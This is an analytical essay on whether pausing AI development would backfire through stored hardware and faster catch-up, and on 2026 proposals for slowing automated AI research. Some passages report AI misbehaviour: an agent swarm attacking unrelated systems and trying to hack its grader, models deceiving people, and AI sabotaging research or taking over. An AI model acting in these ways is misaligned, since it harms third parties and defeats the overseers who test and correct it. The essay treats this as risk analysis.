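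Those leftover improvements matter most because AI researchers can use them up fastest. A better algorithm can run on existing chips, while a new supercomputer takes more than a year to build. Riché also assumed that a training budget 100 times larger lets a company run 10 times as many copies of the finished model, and that 100 times as many copies find improvements 10 times as fast. Under these assumptions, the speed of software progress during takeoff rises with the fourth root of investment.

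He modelled a pause indirectly, by tripling the rate at which developers increase investment before takeoff. He argued that a pause would have a similar effect if it mainly held back software. The maximum speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. When he left out the effect of extra copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. Nearly all of the danger therefore comes from the assumption that a larger training budget lets a company run more AI researchers.

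Effective compute now grows about 50-fold a year, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, so Riché's takeoff would run at 14 times the present pace in one case and 31 times in the other. He called the figures "much more illustrative than predictive" and had chosen several parameters arbitrarily, partly to make takeoff begin around 2040. He also raised investment in Davidson's larger 2023 takeoff model and saw the same trend, but did not consider this enough to confirm his own model.

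One commenter objected that Riché treats the investment pool as fixed. They argued that the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run is what matters, and the world's supply doubles every couple of years. Developers who wait would therefore have a larger pool to draw on, which makes early spending less harmful than in the model. Riché himself listed other weaknesses, including that the number of copies might be much smaller than he assumed, because developers increasingly get better results by having a model do more computation on each task.

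Riché's reasoning counts against a pause that stops software research while companies keep buying chips, which is a narrower conclusion than the one in his title. A cap on training compute does nearly the opposite, because researchers have to reach each level of ability with better algorithms and less compute. If AI automated research under such a cap, Riché's model would predict a slower takeoff than without the cap, because there would be fewer easy improvements left and fewer copies of the AI to find them. The danger would return if the cap ended suddenly just before AI automated research.

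### Testing, correction and the value of gradual progress

A faster rebound is bad for safety only if the time lost to it was worth more than the time gained from the pause. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the fullest case that the lost time is worth more, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argues that people rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they make it safe by watching how it behaves, correcting it and trying again. If AI improves gradually, researchers can test each model before the next one appears and use the models they already trust to help check the new one, but after a sudden improvement, the new system may be far more capable than any person or AI available to correct it.

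Belrose thought a pause would damage this cycle in two ways. While it lasted, safety researchers could test their ideas only on existing models. When it ended, the hardware accumulated in the meantime would produce the sort of jump that leaves no time for correction. She expected governments to exempt hardware research, and calculated from past trends that chips would give 16 times as much computation per dollar after ten years. Ending the pause gradually would help, but she doubted that politicians would manage it.

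She cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, she argued, produced theories that mostly proved useless or misleading. That is a fair warning about research without experiments, but researchers in a pause that began now could study real misbehaviour, because they would have models capable of unauthorised actions in a cybersecurity test.

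Belrose also assumed that takeoff would be slow unless a pause made it fast, because each further gain in a model's performance takes much more compute. But if automated research brought ten or twenty years' worth of progress in a single year, it would break the cycle of testing and correction she relies on, even without a pause. Her premise that sudden progress is dangerous would be a reason to slow AI down at that point.

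*Against “argument from overhang risk”* grants for the sake of argument that time with powerful models is precious, and considers how much of it a rebound would take away. If a slow takeoff would have lasted about two years, safety researchers lose much of that time only if developers use up the overhang within months, and lose none if using it up takes two years or more. The essay calls such a fast rebound unlikely, and adds that a pause gains time outright if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended.

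If takeoff with automated research would last only a year anyway, a hardware overhang could remove less time for careful work than it could in a slower takeoff. But it could still shorten that year. If the chips accumulated during a three-year pause made takeoff 2.5 times as fast, it would last about five months. Safety researchers would gain three years before takeoff and lose about seven months during it. That is a good trade unless a month during takeoff is worth more than about five months of the pause.

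### How much more later time is worth

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT from people's judgements, considered the same trade-off in a 2023 online discussion. He thought faster progress now would tend to mean slower progress later, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers all take time. An extra year of progress now might therefore make dangerous AI arrive only half a year sooner. He was discussing faster progress, but the same arithmetic applies to a pause.

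If people lose a year now and get half a year back later, they break even when a later year is worth twice as much. Christiano thought later time was considerably more valuable, because safety research becomes more useful and society pays more attention as the danger approaches. He guessed that most safety research at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller. Even so, he judged that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, though overhang made it less harmful than it looked.

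If faster progress later cancels a share f of the delay from a pause, the pause does more harm than good when a later year is worth more than 1 ÷ f earlier years. The table assumes that all of the faster progress falls in the more valuable period.

| Kind of pause | Share of the delay that comes back | A later year must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Any pause with full catch-up | 100% | 1 earlier year |
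| Three-year cap on training compute | 57% | 1.7 earlier years |
| Christiano's illustration | 50% | 2 earlier years |
| Three-year halt to capabilities research | 14% | 7 earlier years |

The overhang objection is therefore much stronger against a cap than against a halt. Over three years, a cap delays AI by only about 15 months' worth of progress because algorithms keep improving, and more than half of that delay is undone when the stored chips go into use. A halt delays AI by three years, of which about five months are undone.

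Nobody has measured how much more a later year is worth than an earlier one, and the difference changes as AI advances. In 2023, "later" meant a distant period when AI would help with research. AI already does a large part of the work at Anthropic, so late 2026 may well belong to that period, which would make time gained now worth more than Christiano's comparison suggests. His claim that progress now slows progress later is also uncertain. A researcher at AI Impacts replied that preliminary data on AI and other technologies showed no sign of slower progress after a large advance.

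### The threshold argument

Altman and others had hoped that if AI developers always used most of the available hardware, change would at least be gradual. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* answers that small increases in ability can have sudden effects once AI passes a threshold. Our ancestors became more intelligent gradually, but humans took over the world very quickly on the timescale of evolution, and other animals had no time to adapt.

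The page describes a hypothetical AI system that needs a significant share of the world's computers to run. Few extra copies could run alongside it, so there is no hardware overhang of the older kind. But the system might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and soon afterwards the same computers could run a thousand systems that think thousands of times faster than people. There is room for such gains because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

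This is a good reply to the hope that full use of hardware guarantees gradual change, because developers can use every chip they have and still use them inefficiently. But the argument doesn't show how quickly AI would find the improvements. A system that occupied much of the world's hardware would leave few chips free for experiments, so the compute bottleneck would be especially severe. Chip supply did not limit human evolution, so the comparison with it can't settle whether the change would take weeks or decades.

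### The reply from automated research

The threshold argument comes close to a more general reply to people who oppose a pause because of hardware overhang. The version below is a reconstruction from several writers' arguments, and none of them puts it in quite this form:

1. Sudden progress is dangerous because people cannot test and correct AI quickly enough.
2. The largest and most sudden acceleration will come when AI research no longer waits for people.
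3. It will come when AI reaches a certain level of ability, whether or not there has been a pause.
4. So avoiding a pause does not avoid sudden progress, and people who fear it should care most about how well prepared the world is when AI reaches that level.

The second step is the weakest. If full automation brings a multiplier of 20, the reply is strong, since few plausible pauses could produce a comparable rebound. If a shortage of experiments limits the multiplier to 2 or 3, the rebound from suddenly ending a long cap could be just as abrupt. The evidence for a higher figure is mostly guesses and models.

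The third step holds for whether the acceleration happens, but not for how fast it goes. Riché's model illustrates how a pause can leave AI researchers with more chips and more undiscovered improvements. So someone who accepts every other step might still prefer to reach automated research with less hardware in the world. The conclusion also doesn't show that a pause would help, because that depends on people using the time well, whether for safety research, laws or agreements between governments.

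The debate has nonetheless moved toward automated AI research. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have urged governments to act because such research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across in San Francisco is about AI improving itself and whether to slow progress to prevent an explosion, but he doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

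### Pausing now

The timing of a pause determines which models safety researchers can work with and how stored hardware is used afterwards. In *AI pause*, a short 2026 essay, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues for an immediate pause. She disagrees with people who want to wait until the last possible moment so that the best AI is available to help with safety research. She says that nobody can stop the industry at a precise moment, and that by the time everyone is sure the models are dangerous, it will be very late to start. She also expects one pause to make the next easier, because governments would already have a system for pausing and the public would have seen it work.

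Commenters questioned that last point. One said the measures against Covid-19 left behind an organised opposition as well as useful experience. Another thought that a pause while the risk was still low might let China catch up and discredit the idea of pausing, and saw about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. Others argued that the US government's recent restrictions on new models showed it could act quickly at home, though one of them expected an agreement with China to take longer.

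A short pause now might also do little for the period when preparation is most useful, just before AI becomes dangerous. Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls this range of AI ability the critical window. If a six-month pause ends before the window opens, AI reaches the window later but passes through it at the usual speed. If the stored hardware is still speeding up progress by then, AI passes through faster and the pause has made matters slightly worse. This effect shrinks as the gap between the end of the pause and the window grows.

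That gap may now be short. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027. If he is roughly right, a six-month pause starting at the end of 2026 would end with AI less than a year from leading research, and the rebound would lead directly into the window. A pause now makes more sense if it lasts long enough to cover the window or ends gradually.

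Some critics of a pause expect no rebound. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) warns that a pause would end the investment boom and bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips, and people might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This objection and the one from hardware overhang cannot both be right about the same pause, because a burst of catch-up growth depends on investors returning soon after the pause ends, and in an AI winter they would stay away.

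### Pausing just before AI automates research

A later pause would give safety researchers the most capable AI assistants available. Carlsmith (2026) explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that human safety researchers are few and slow, so a pause may have to last a very long time if they do all the work themselves. With AI doing much of the research, a few years might achieve far more. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers those few years the most valuable and thinks a large group of countries could probably secure them by controlling compute.

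They could not do so indefinitely, because better algorithms make small stocks of chips more powerful. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue group with 10% of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and a group with 1% in about four and a half. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, the first group would need one year and the second two. As Carlsmith notes, a halt would probably slow research on algorithms. But AI that was almost able to automate this research could speed it up again, so a late pause might fail sooner than an early one.

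*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* gives further reasons to doubt that governments and companies would stop at the right moment. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that the pressure to continue would be intense. AI good enough to help with safety research would also help with capabilities research, and would probably be better at the latter because the results are easier to measure. Secret research would become harder to detect once it no longer needed a team of experts. The essay concedes that mass unemployment might turn the public against AI enough to outweigh these obstacles.

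Nobody knows exactly where the point of automation lies, either. If officials aim to stop just short of it and misjudge by a few months, the pause comes too late. Even if they time it correctly, one good idea from a small team could take AI past that point, with all the accumulated hardware ready to run it. Calero therefore prefers a slowdown that begins before the window and continues through it, although he thinks a full pause could be right if danger would appear suddenly and without warning signs.

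A slowdown that begins early can also weaken a later one. Stein-Perlman points out in *Slowing AI* that a temporary ban on the largest training runs lets less advanced companies catch up with the leaders. The leaders then have less room to slow down voluntarily when the risk is greatest. He advises anyone slowing AI now to preserve their lead where possible.

### Keeping people in the loop

Developers could also let AI research continue but require people to approve each important step. This directly addresses the cause of the human-out-of-the-loop speed-up, and Amdahl's law shows how strict the requirement would have to be. If AI works 50 times faster than people, then to hold the overall speed-up to 10 times, human steps need to take up about 8% of the time that a project used to take. The share rises to about 23% for a limit of 4 times and 49% for a limit of 2 times.

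So a signature at the end of each project would slow research very little. To slow it more, people would have to spend weeks reading results, testing the new model and deciding what to do next, which is also the work that Belrose's cycle of testing and correction requires. They would also have to understand what they were approving, but if AI researchers produced 20 times as many results, a review team of the same size would have to ignore most of them or trust AI summaries. Every company would have a strong commercial reason to shorten the human steps unless its competitors had to keep them too.

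Keeping people in the loop would add little to the stock of chips, because research and training would continue throughout. But it would create a reserve of unused research speed. A developer whose AI could work 50 times faster than people, but whose rules held it to 4 times, could remove most of that limit overnight by dropping the human steps, without buying any chips. The time its experiments took would be the only remaining constraint.

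## Proposals for slowing AI, and how they handle both speed-ups

Most of the detailed proposals from 2026 for slowing AI aim to hold back automated research, and few rely on a simple cap on training runs. They would usually let chip factories keep running, so hardware or some other unused capacity would build up during the slowdown. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Input it limits | What builds up | Effect on automated research | How it ends |
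|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next (14 days at Anthropic, 60–90 in Amodei's proposed law) | Research labour from the newest model | Weeks or months of unused AI ability | Delays each new AI researcher | The model starts work when the wait is over |
| A 15% cap on capabilities research | Share of a company's compute | Chips that serve customers but could return to research | Slows it from the first day | A more durable regime takes over, or research compute jumps |
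| Plan A, a deal between the United States and China | Training at first, then dangerous algorithms | A very large stock of chips, and algorithms that nobody may use | Countries decide together how far it may go | People hand over control to safe AI, or the deal fails and both sides destroy chips |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) proposed agreement | All work that makes leading models more capable | Chips, if factories keep making them | Stops it | Work resumes after several years, or the agreement collapses |

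### The open letter and Amodei's first essay

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). According to The AI Daily Brief, the letter had over 1,100 signatures on the day it came out, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

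The letter doesn't set a speed or limit any input. It matters because people inside the companies identified automated research as the thing to slow down and said the means to do so did not yet exist. Lifland and colleagues are less pessimistic. They think the US government could make American companies slow down now with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

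In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI progress had recently accelerated. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

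He also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent. Using them to study the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Like Christiano, he values extra time more when AI is close to being dangerous, and he thinks it is close now.

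His plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators do not slow research, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to slow down.

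### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a law that would include a speed limit. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. AI companies have long used their models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Amodei thinks no company should attempt what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He proposed a waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

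Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said this had let staff move to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

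During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research, and its researchers can keep working on capabilities with older models. Its chips stay in use, so the rule creates no hardware overhang.

A fixed wait is more restrictive when research is faster. Suppose a company needs each finished model's help to build the next one. If building a model takes four months, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 12% longer. If automated research cut the building time to a month, the same wait would make the cycle almost 50% longer, and if it cut the time to a week, the cycle would take three times as long as without the wait. A 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers worked. This makes a fixed wait useful as a speed limit, since it would slow runaway research a lot while having little effect on ordinary research.

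The real delay would be smaller, because older models would keep doing research in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates from an AI takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
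| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he called generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in many small steps.

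Lifland estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Researchers keep finding better methods during those weeks, and the later training run can use them, which makes up for more than nine-tenths of the delay. This is catch-up growth on a small scale, caused by better software, whereas after a longer pause it would come from stored hardware.

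Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumed that Anthropic would need six more generations of models to reach a system that it could no longer stop. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the rule would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months. By the same calculation, the longer wait would gain 12 to 18 months. Assuming that progress stops favours the proposal, and Lifland's estimates are much lower, partly because they allow research to continue during the wait.

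He also objected that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait unless competitors had to do the same, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any opportunity to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence over the rest of the industry and would lose it by falling behind. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Lifland estimates that choosing between 14 and 60 days changes the date of full automation by only about six weeks, so a leader that went further alone would risk a fairly small part of its lead.

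Lifland welcomed the waiting period, including the 14-day trial, as practice in slowing down, but wanted a longer one. He mainly disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as he could without losing to China.

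In August, Lifland and colleagues had already suggested a much longer lag, with companies allowed to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This lag would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. But it would create a larger reserve of unused capability. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a company that dropped the rule could switch overnight to AI researchers able to handle tasks nearly five times as long.

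### Moving compute away from research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish each purpose's share of compute. An independent auditor would check the results. On the proposal's website, they suggest a report every two weeks that includes descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities.

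The proposal gives two invented examples of what a company might report.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer traffic that the company later uses for training, which also counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, and they include the compute for running AI agents that assist with capabilities research. The limit therefore restrains automated research directly, because the AI agents and their experiments have to share the same small allowance.

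Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The estimate depends on how close the explosion would otherwise be and on how strongly research depends on compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* provides a figure for the second of these. It estimates that a company with a tenth of the compute for experiments, AI researchers and training would go through takeoff about 6 times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If smaller cuts follow the same curve, then:

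- cut in research compute: 64 ÷ 15 = 4.3 times
- slowdown: 4.3^0.78 = 3.1 times (because 10^0.78 = 6)

At that rate, six months of progress would take about 18.5 months, a delay of just over a year. Larsen and Dean's estimate is therefore reasonable if AI would otherwise be about six months from an intelligence explosion when the cap begins. That would be mid-2027, when Claude would be leading Anthropic's research according to Todd's extrapolation. Across the 80% interval, the delay for the same six months of progress would be 7 to 16 months.

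A cap set as a share of a company's compute also loosens as the company grows. If its total compute triples every year, after about 16 months a 15% cap will allow more research compute than the company used before the cap. Serving more customers would bring in more revenue, which the company could spend on chips.

In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), better algorithms come from experiments, and the length of task that AI can do grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth of ability. A cap on the share of compute used for research would lower research compute once without changing its later growth. By this reasoning, it would delay progress once, by roughly 16 months, and progress would then return to its old rate. However, the model assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, so it cannot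 show how the cap would work after AI had taken over the research.

If a government lifted the cap all at once, a company could return from 15% to 64% and immediately have 4.3 times as much research compute without buying any chips. Software progress would become 2.6 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, with the same allowance for duplicated work as before, and 3.1 times as fast by the curve above. That is close to the effect of the chips stored up in a three-year halt, although the cap might have lasted only a year.

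The company would have to turn away customers to get the chips back, but it would have a strong reason to do so if it expected to automate its research. Larsen and Dean do not intend a return to 64%. They say that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use it to set up a more durable regime. If that regime were not ready, officials could still raise the cap by a tenth of its current level every month, spreading the increase over 15 months.

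A stricter limit on compute for capabilities research would gain more time but allow a larger speed-up if it were lifted. One option that Lifland and colleagues proposed in August would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. If that share suddenly returned to 64%, capabilities research would have 13 times as much compute, and software progress would become five to seven times as fast.

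*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) compares a cap on research compute with a lag in the use of new models. It slightly favours the cap but recommends ideally using both, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more long-term benefits. This makes sense if AI is still taking over the research, because experiments already need chips, while access to the newest model matters more as people do less of the work. Using both would also protect against one rule failing, since a company that escaped the cap would still have to use older models as researchers.

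### Plan A

The longest delays would come from agreements between countries. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a world in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the United States and China decide to slow down. The AI Futures Project recommends this "Plan A" but does not expect governments to carry it out.

Under the plan described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries, followed by the rest of the world, declare their AI chips and stop all new training, while people go on using existing models. Training resumes after long negotiations, on condition that the leading companies publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models. Countries that object to a line of research can then try to agree on a ban. In the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts, the world pauses again. Rodriguez and Cox, writing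 about an interview with Kokotajlo, note that this pause may continue indefinitely if nobody has found out how to make more powerful systems safe.

Plan A deliberately allows the stock of chips to grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that the plan needs some AI progress because more capable AI would help with safety research during the slowdown, and that progress through compute is easier to control than progress through algorithms. Inspectors can watch a data centre and soldiers can guard it, but anybody can copy a published algorithm. Spare compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could keep models that reason in readable text and make up for the lost performance with more chips.

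Carlsmith's point that better software makes any unrestrained compute more powerful supports this choice. Plan A cites a colleague's estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith uses, in about five years that project could match what the whole world's chips could do at the start. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate, it would need a little over two years. Plan A would publish algorithms, which would help such a project. The plan therefore works only if companies find few powerful new algorithms or agree not to pursue them. Plan A estimates that secret projects could use 38% of all progress in capabilities under full publication, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. It puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20%.

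This approach would create a far larger hardware overhang than any ordinary pause. The author calls the extra chips "dry tinder" and concedes that, if the deal failed, they could easily make matters worse than if there had been no slowdown. To reduce that risk, the plan has America build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. Each country's rival could easily seize its data centres, so each country would destroy its own chips before leaving the deal. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves, agreed in advance, that roughly preserved the balance between them before the deal.

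Davidson criticizes this part of the plan in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, where he asks how bad it would be to make an intelligence explosion ten times faster. Under the formula used earlier for stored hardware, research would run ten times faster with about 31 times as many chips, which would accumulate in five years if the stock doubled every year. Davidson adds that unused software would pile up too. Companies could study dangerous algorithms and publish them, but a consortium of countries would forbid their use, so a country that broke the deal could use all of them almost at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion.

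Plan A therefore combines many chips with many unused software improvements, the two conditions that made takeoff fastest in Riché's model. Its safety depends on destroying almost all of the extra hardware. If the hardware stock had grown 100-fold and a tenth of it survived, ten times the original stock would remain, enough to make research almost five times as fast.

The deal would also have to last a long time. The same author reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, or 19% over three years. The danger would be greatest towards the end, because the stock of chips would keep growing. Larsen has accepted that building the chips is a good idea only if more compute brings large benefits, inspections are reliable and both sides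 really would destroy their data centres. The last two conditions would have to hold during a crisis between two nuclear powers, and nobody can test beforehand whether both sides would go through with the destruction.

The author still gives a ten-year Plan A, carried out well, a 95% chance of leading to a great future. He gives a 50% chance to a ten-year slowdown through harsh compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 20% to no slowdown. He is judging his own plan, but the large gap between the first two estimates shows that he thinks the outcome depends heavily on what researchers do with the time.

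### MIRI's agreement and the fate of the chips

The AI Futures Project uses the name Plan S for a full halt such as the one MIRI proposes. The world would stop making leading AI models more capable. In the versions Plan A considers best, development would resume after several years of thought and planning. A full halt completely restrains automated research for as long as countries obey it. It also avoids Plan A's stock of forbidden algorithms, if research on them stops.

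Plan A raises two objections to a full halt. First, it argues that arms treaties eventually fail, and that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, perhaps in worse political conditions than today's. Second, it argues that secret projects become more dangerous the longer a halt lasts. It still recommends a full halt to anyone who expects the agreement to be stable and thinks that more capable AI would add little to safety research or be too risky to build.

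The first objection is partly about hardware, so its strength depends on chip production. If spending on AI chips stayed at its 2026 level for ten years, the world's stock would grow about 7-fold with no further improvement in chips, and about 100-fold if they kept improving by 49% a year. These estimates use the same figures as for a three-year halt and ignore chips that wear out. Over three years, the growth was 3-fold and 5-fold respectively. A halt of a few years can therefore allow ordinary chip production, but one that might last a decade also needs limits on chip making or design. Without them, its collapse would be about as dangerous as the collapse of Plan A.

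Carlsmith thinks such controls have a chance because AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than international agreements, though fairly pessimistic about both. He adds that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

### Whether the United States can slow down alone

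Domestic limits are easier to introduce but raise the objection that China would catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a Forethought analysis, argues that the United States could adopt them without letting that happen. The US lead in research is only a few months, but the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a gap that would take years to close. The analysis estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. The American company could give up some of that speed and still keep pace.

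Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might be less of a sacrifice than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Slower progress would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, a rival could erase much of their lead overnight.

His figures allow a check on the 15% cap. Suppose the American company follows it and the Chinese company, with no cap, puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's first example. For every 100 chips the Chinese company owns, the American one owns 350:

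- American research compute: 15% of 350 = 53 chips
- Chinese research compute: 64% of 100 = 64 chips

The American company would have 18% less research compute. Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so the company's research would be about 10% slower and its lead would shrink gradually. A cap of 18% would keep the two companies level. The American company could therefore sustain the 15% cap for a year or so, but only just. The 5% limit that Lifland and colleagues suggested would let an unrestrained Chinese company do research nearly twice as fast as the American one.

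Parrack considers the objections that the comparison would look worse if China pooled all its chips in a single project and American companies could not do the same, or if export controls failed. But Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese developers learn from American models and may steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Parrack's argument covers a slowdown of moderate length. Lifland believes that safety needs many years, much longer than the American lead, and that an agreement with China will therefore probably be necessary.

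### Conditional pauses and rising ceilings

A proposal can end a pause when a safety condition is met, or raise a ceiling on a schedule. Amodei's proposed law includes the first approach, since it would let the government block a training run or the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic has also set itself a condition. According to The Straits Times, it will extend the delay to pretraining if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. But Anthropic will judge that progress itself, and its competitors will keep training in the meantime.

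Lifland and colleagues describe a stricter form, in which outside assessors would enforce a limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe each month. A company that stayed just below this limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year, so the example is not very cautious. The advantage over a cap on compute is that this approach rewards companies for choosing safer methods and lets them proceed when the evidence is good. But it depends on judgements that experts cannot yet make reliably. Lifland and colleagues consider it the best system in principle but the most vulnerable to a dishonest or incompetent government.

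Another problem with conditional pauses is that stored hardware keeps accumulating until somebody meets the condition, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. As the reserve grows, the company has more to gain from a favourable assessment. If the assessors approve, the company can use the whole reserve at once, unless a separate rule controls the restart.

A rising ceiling avoids such a jump, but it rises regardless of danger, and a reserve still builds up if the hardware supply grows faster than the ceiling. Suppose developers could increase their largest training runs fivefold in a year. After a complete one-year pause, they could immediately do a run five times larger. If the ceiling had instead risen by 7% a month, the largest permitted run would have grown 2.2-fold, and removing the ceiling would allow a further 2.2-fold increase.

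Calero prefers rising caps or variable taxes to a complete pause. He argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pausing too early would deprive officials of information about when AI will become dangerous. The paper proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute and a progressive tax on whatever it uses below the cap. A separate limit on each training run would make evasion harder. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax is for harms that grow steadily and that society can adapt to.

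The cap matters most for automated research. A tax discourages research that is only slightly profitable, but a company about to automate its research might expect such large gains that it would pay almost any rate.

A government could also combine the two approaches by linking the ceiling to measured capabilities. Lifland and colleagues suggest adjusting the minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to customers and to safety work in this way. Officials would regularly test the companies' internal models, partly with private benchmarks so that companies could not train for the tests. They could raise the minimums if AI advanced faster than expected and lower them if it advanced more slowly. This would respond to either kind of speed-up, since a burst of catch-up growth or automated research would raise test scores. But the tests would have to stay informative as models improved,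 and evaluators already find research ability increasingly hard to measure.
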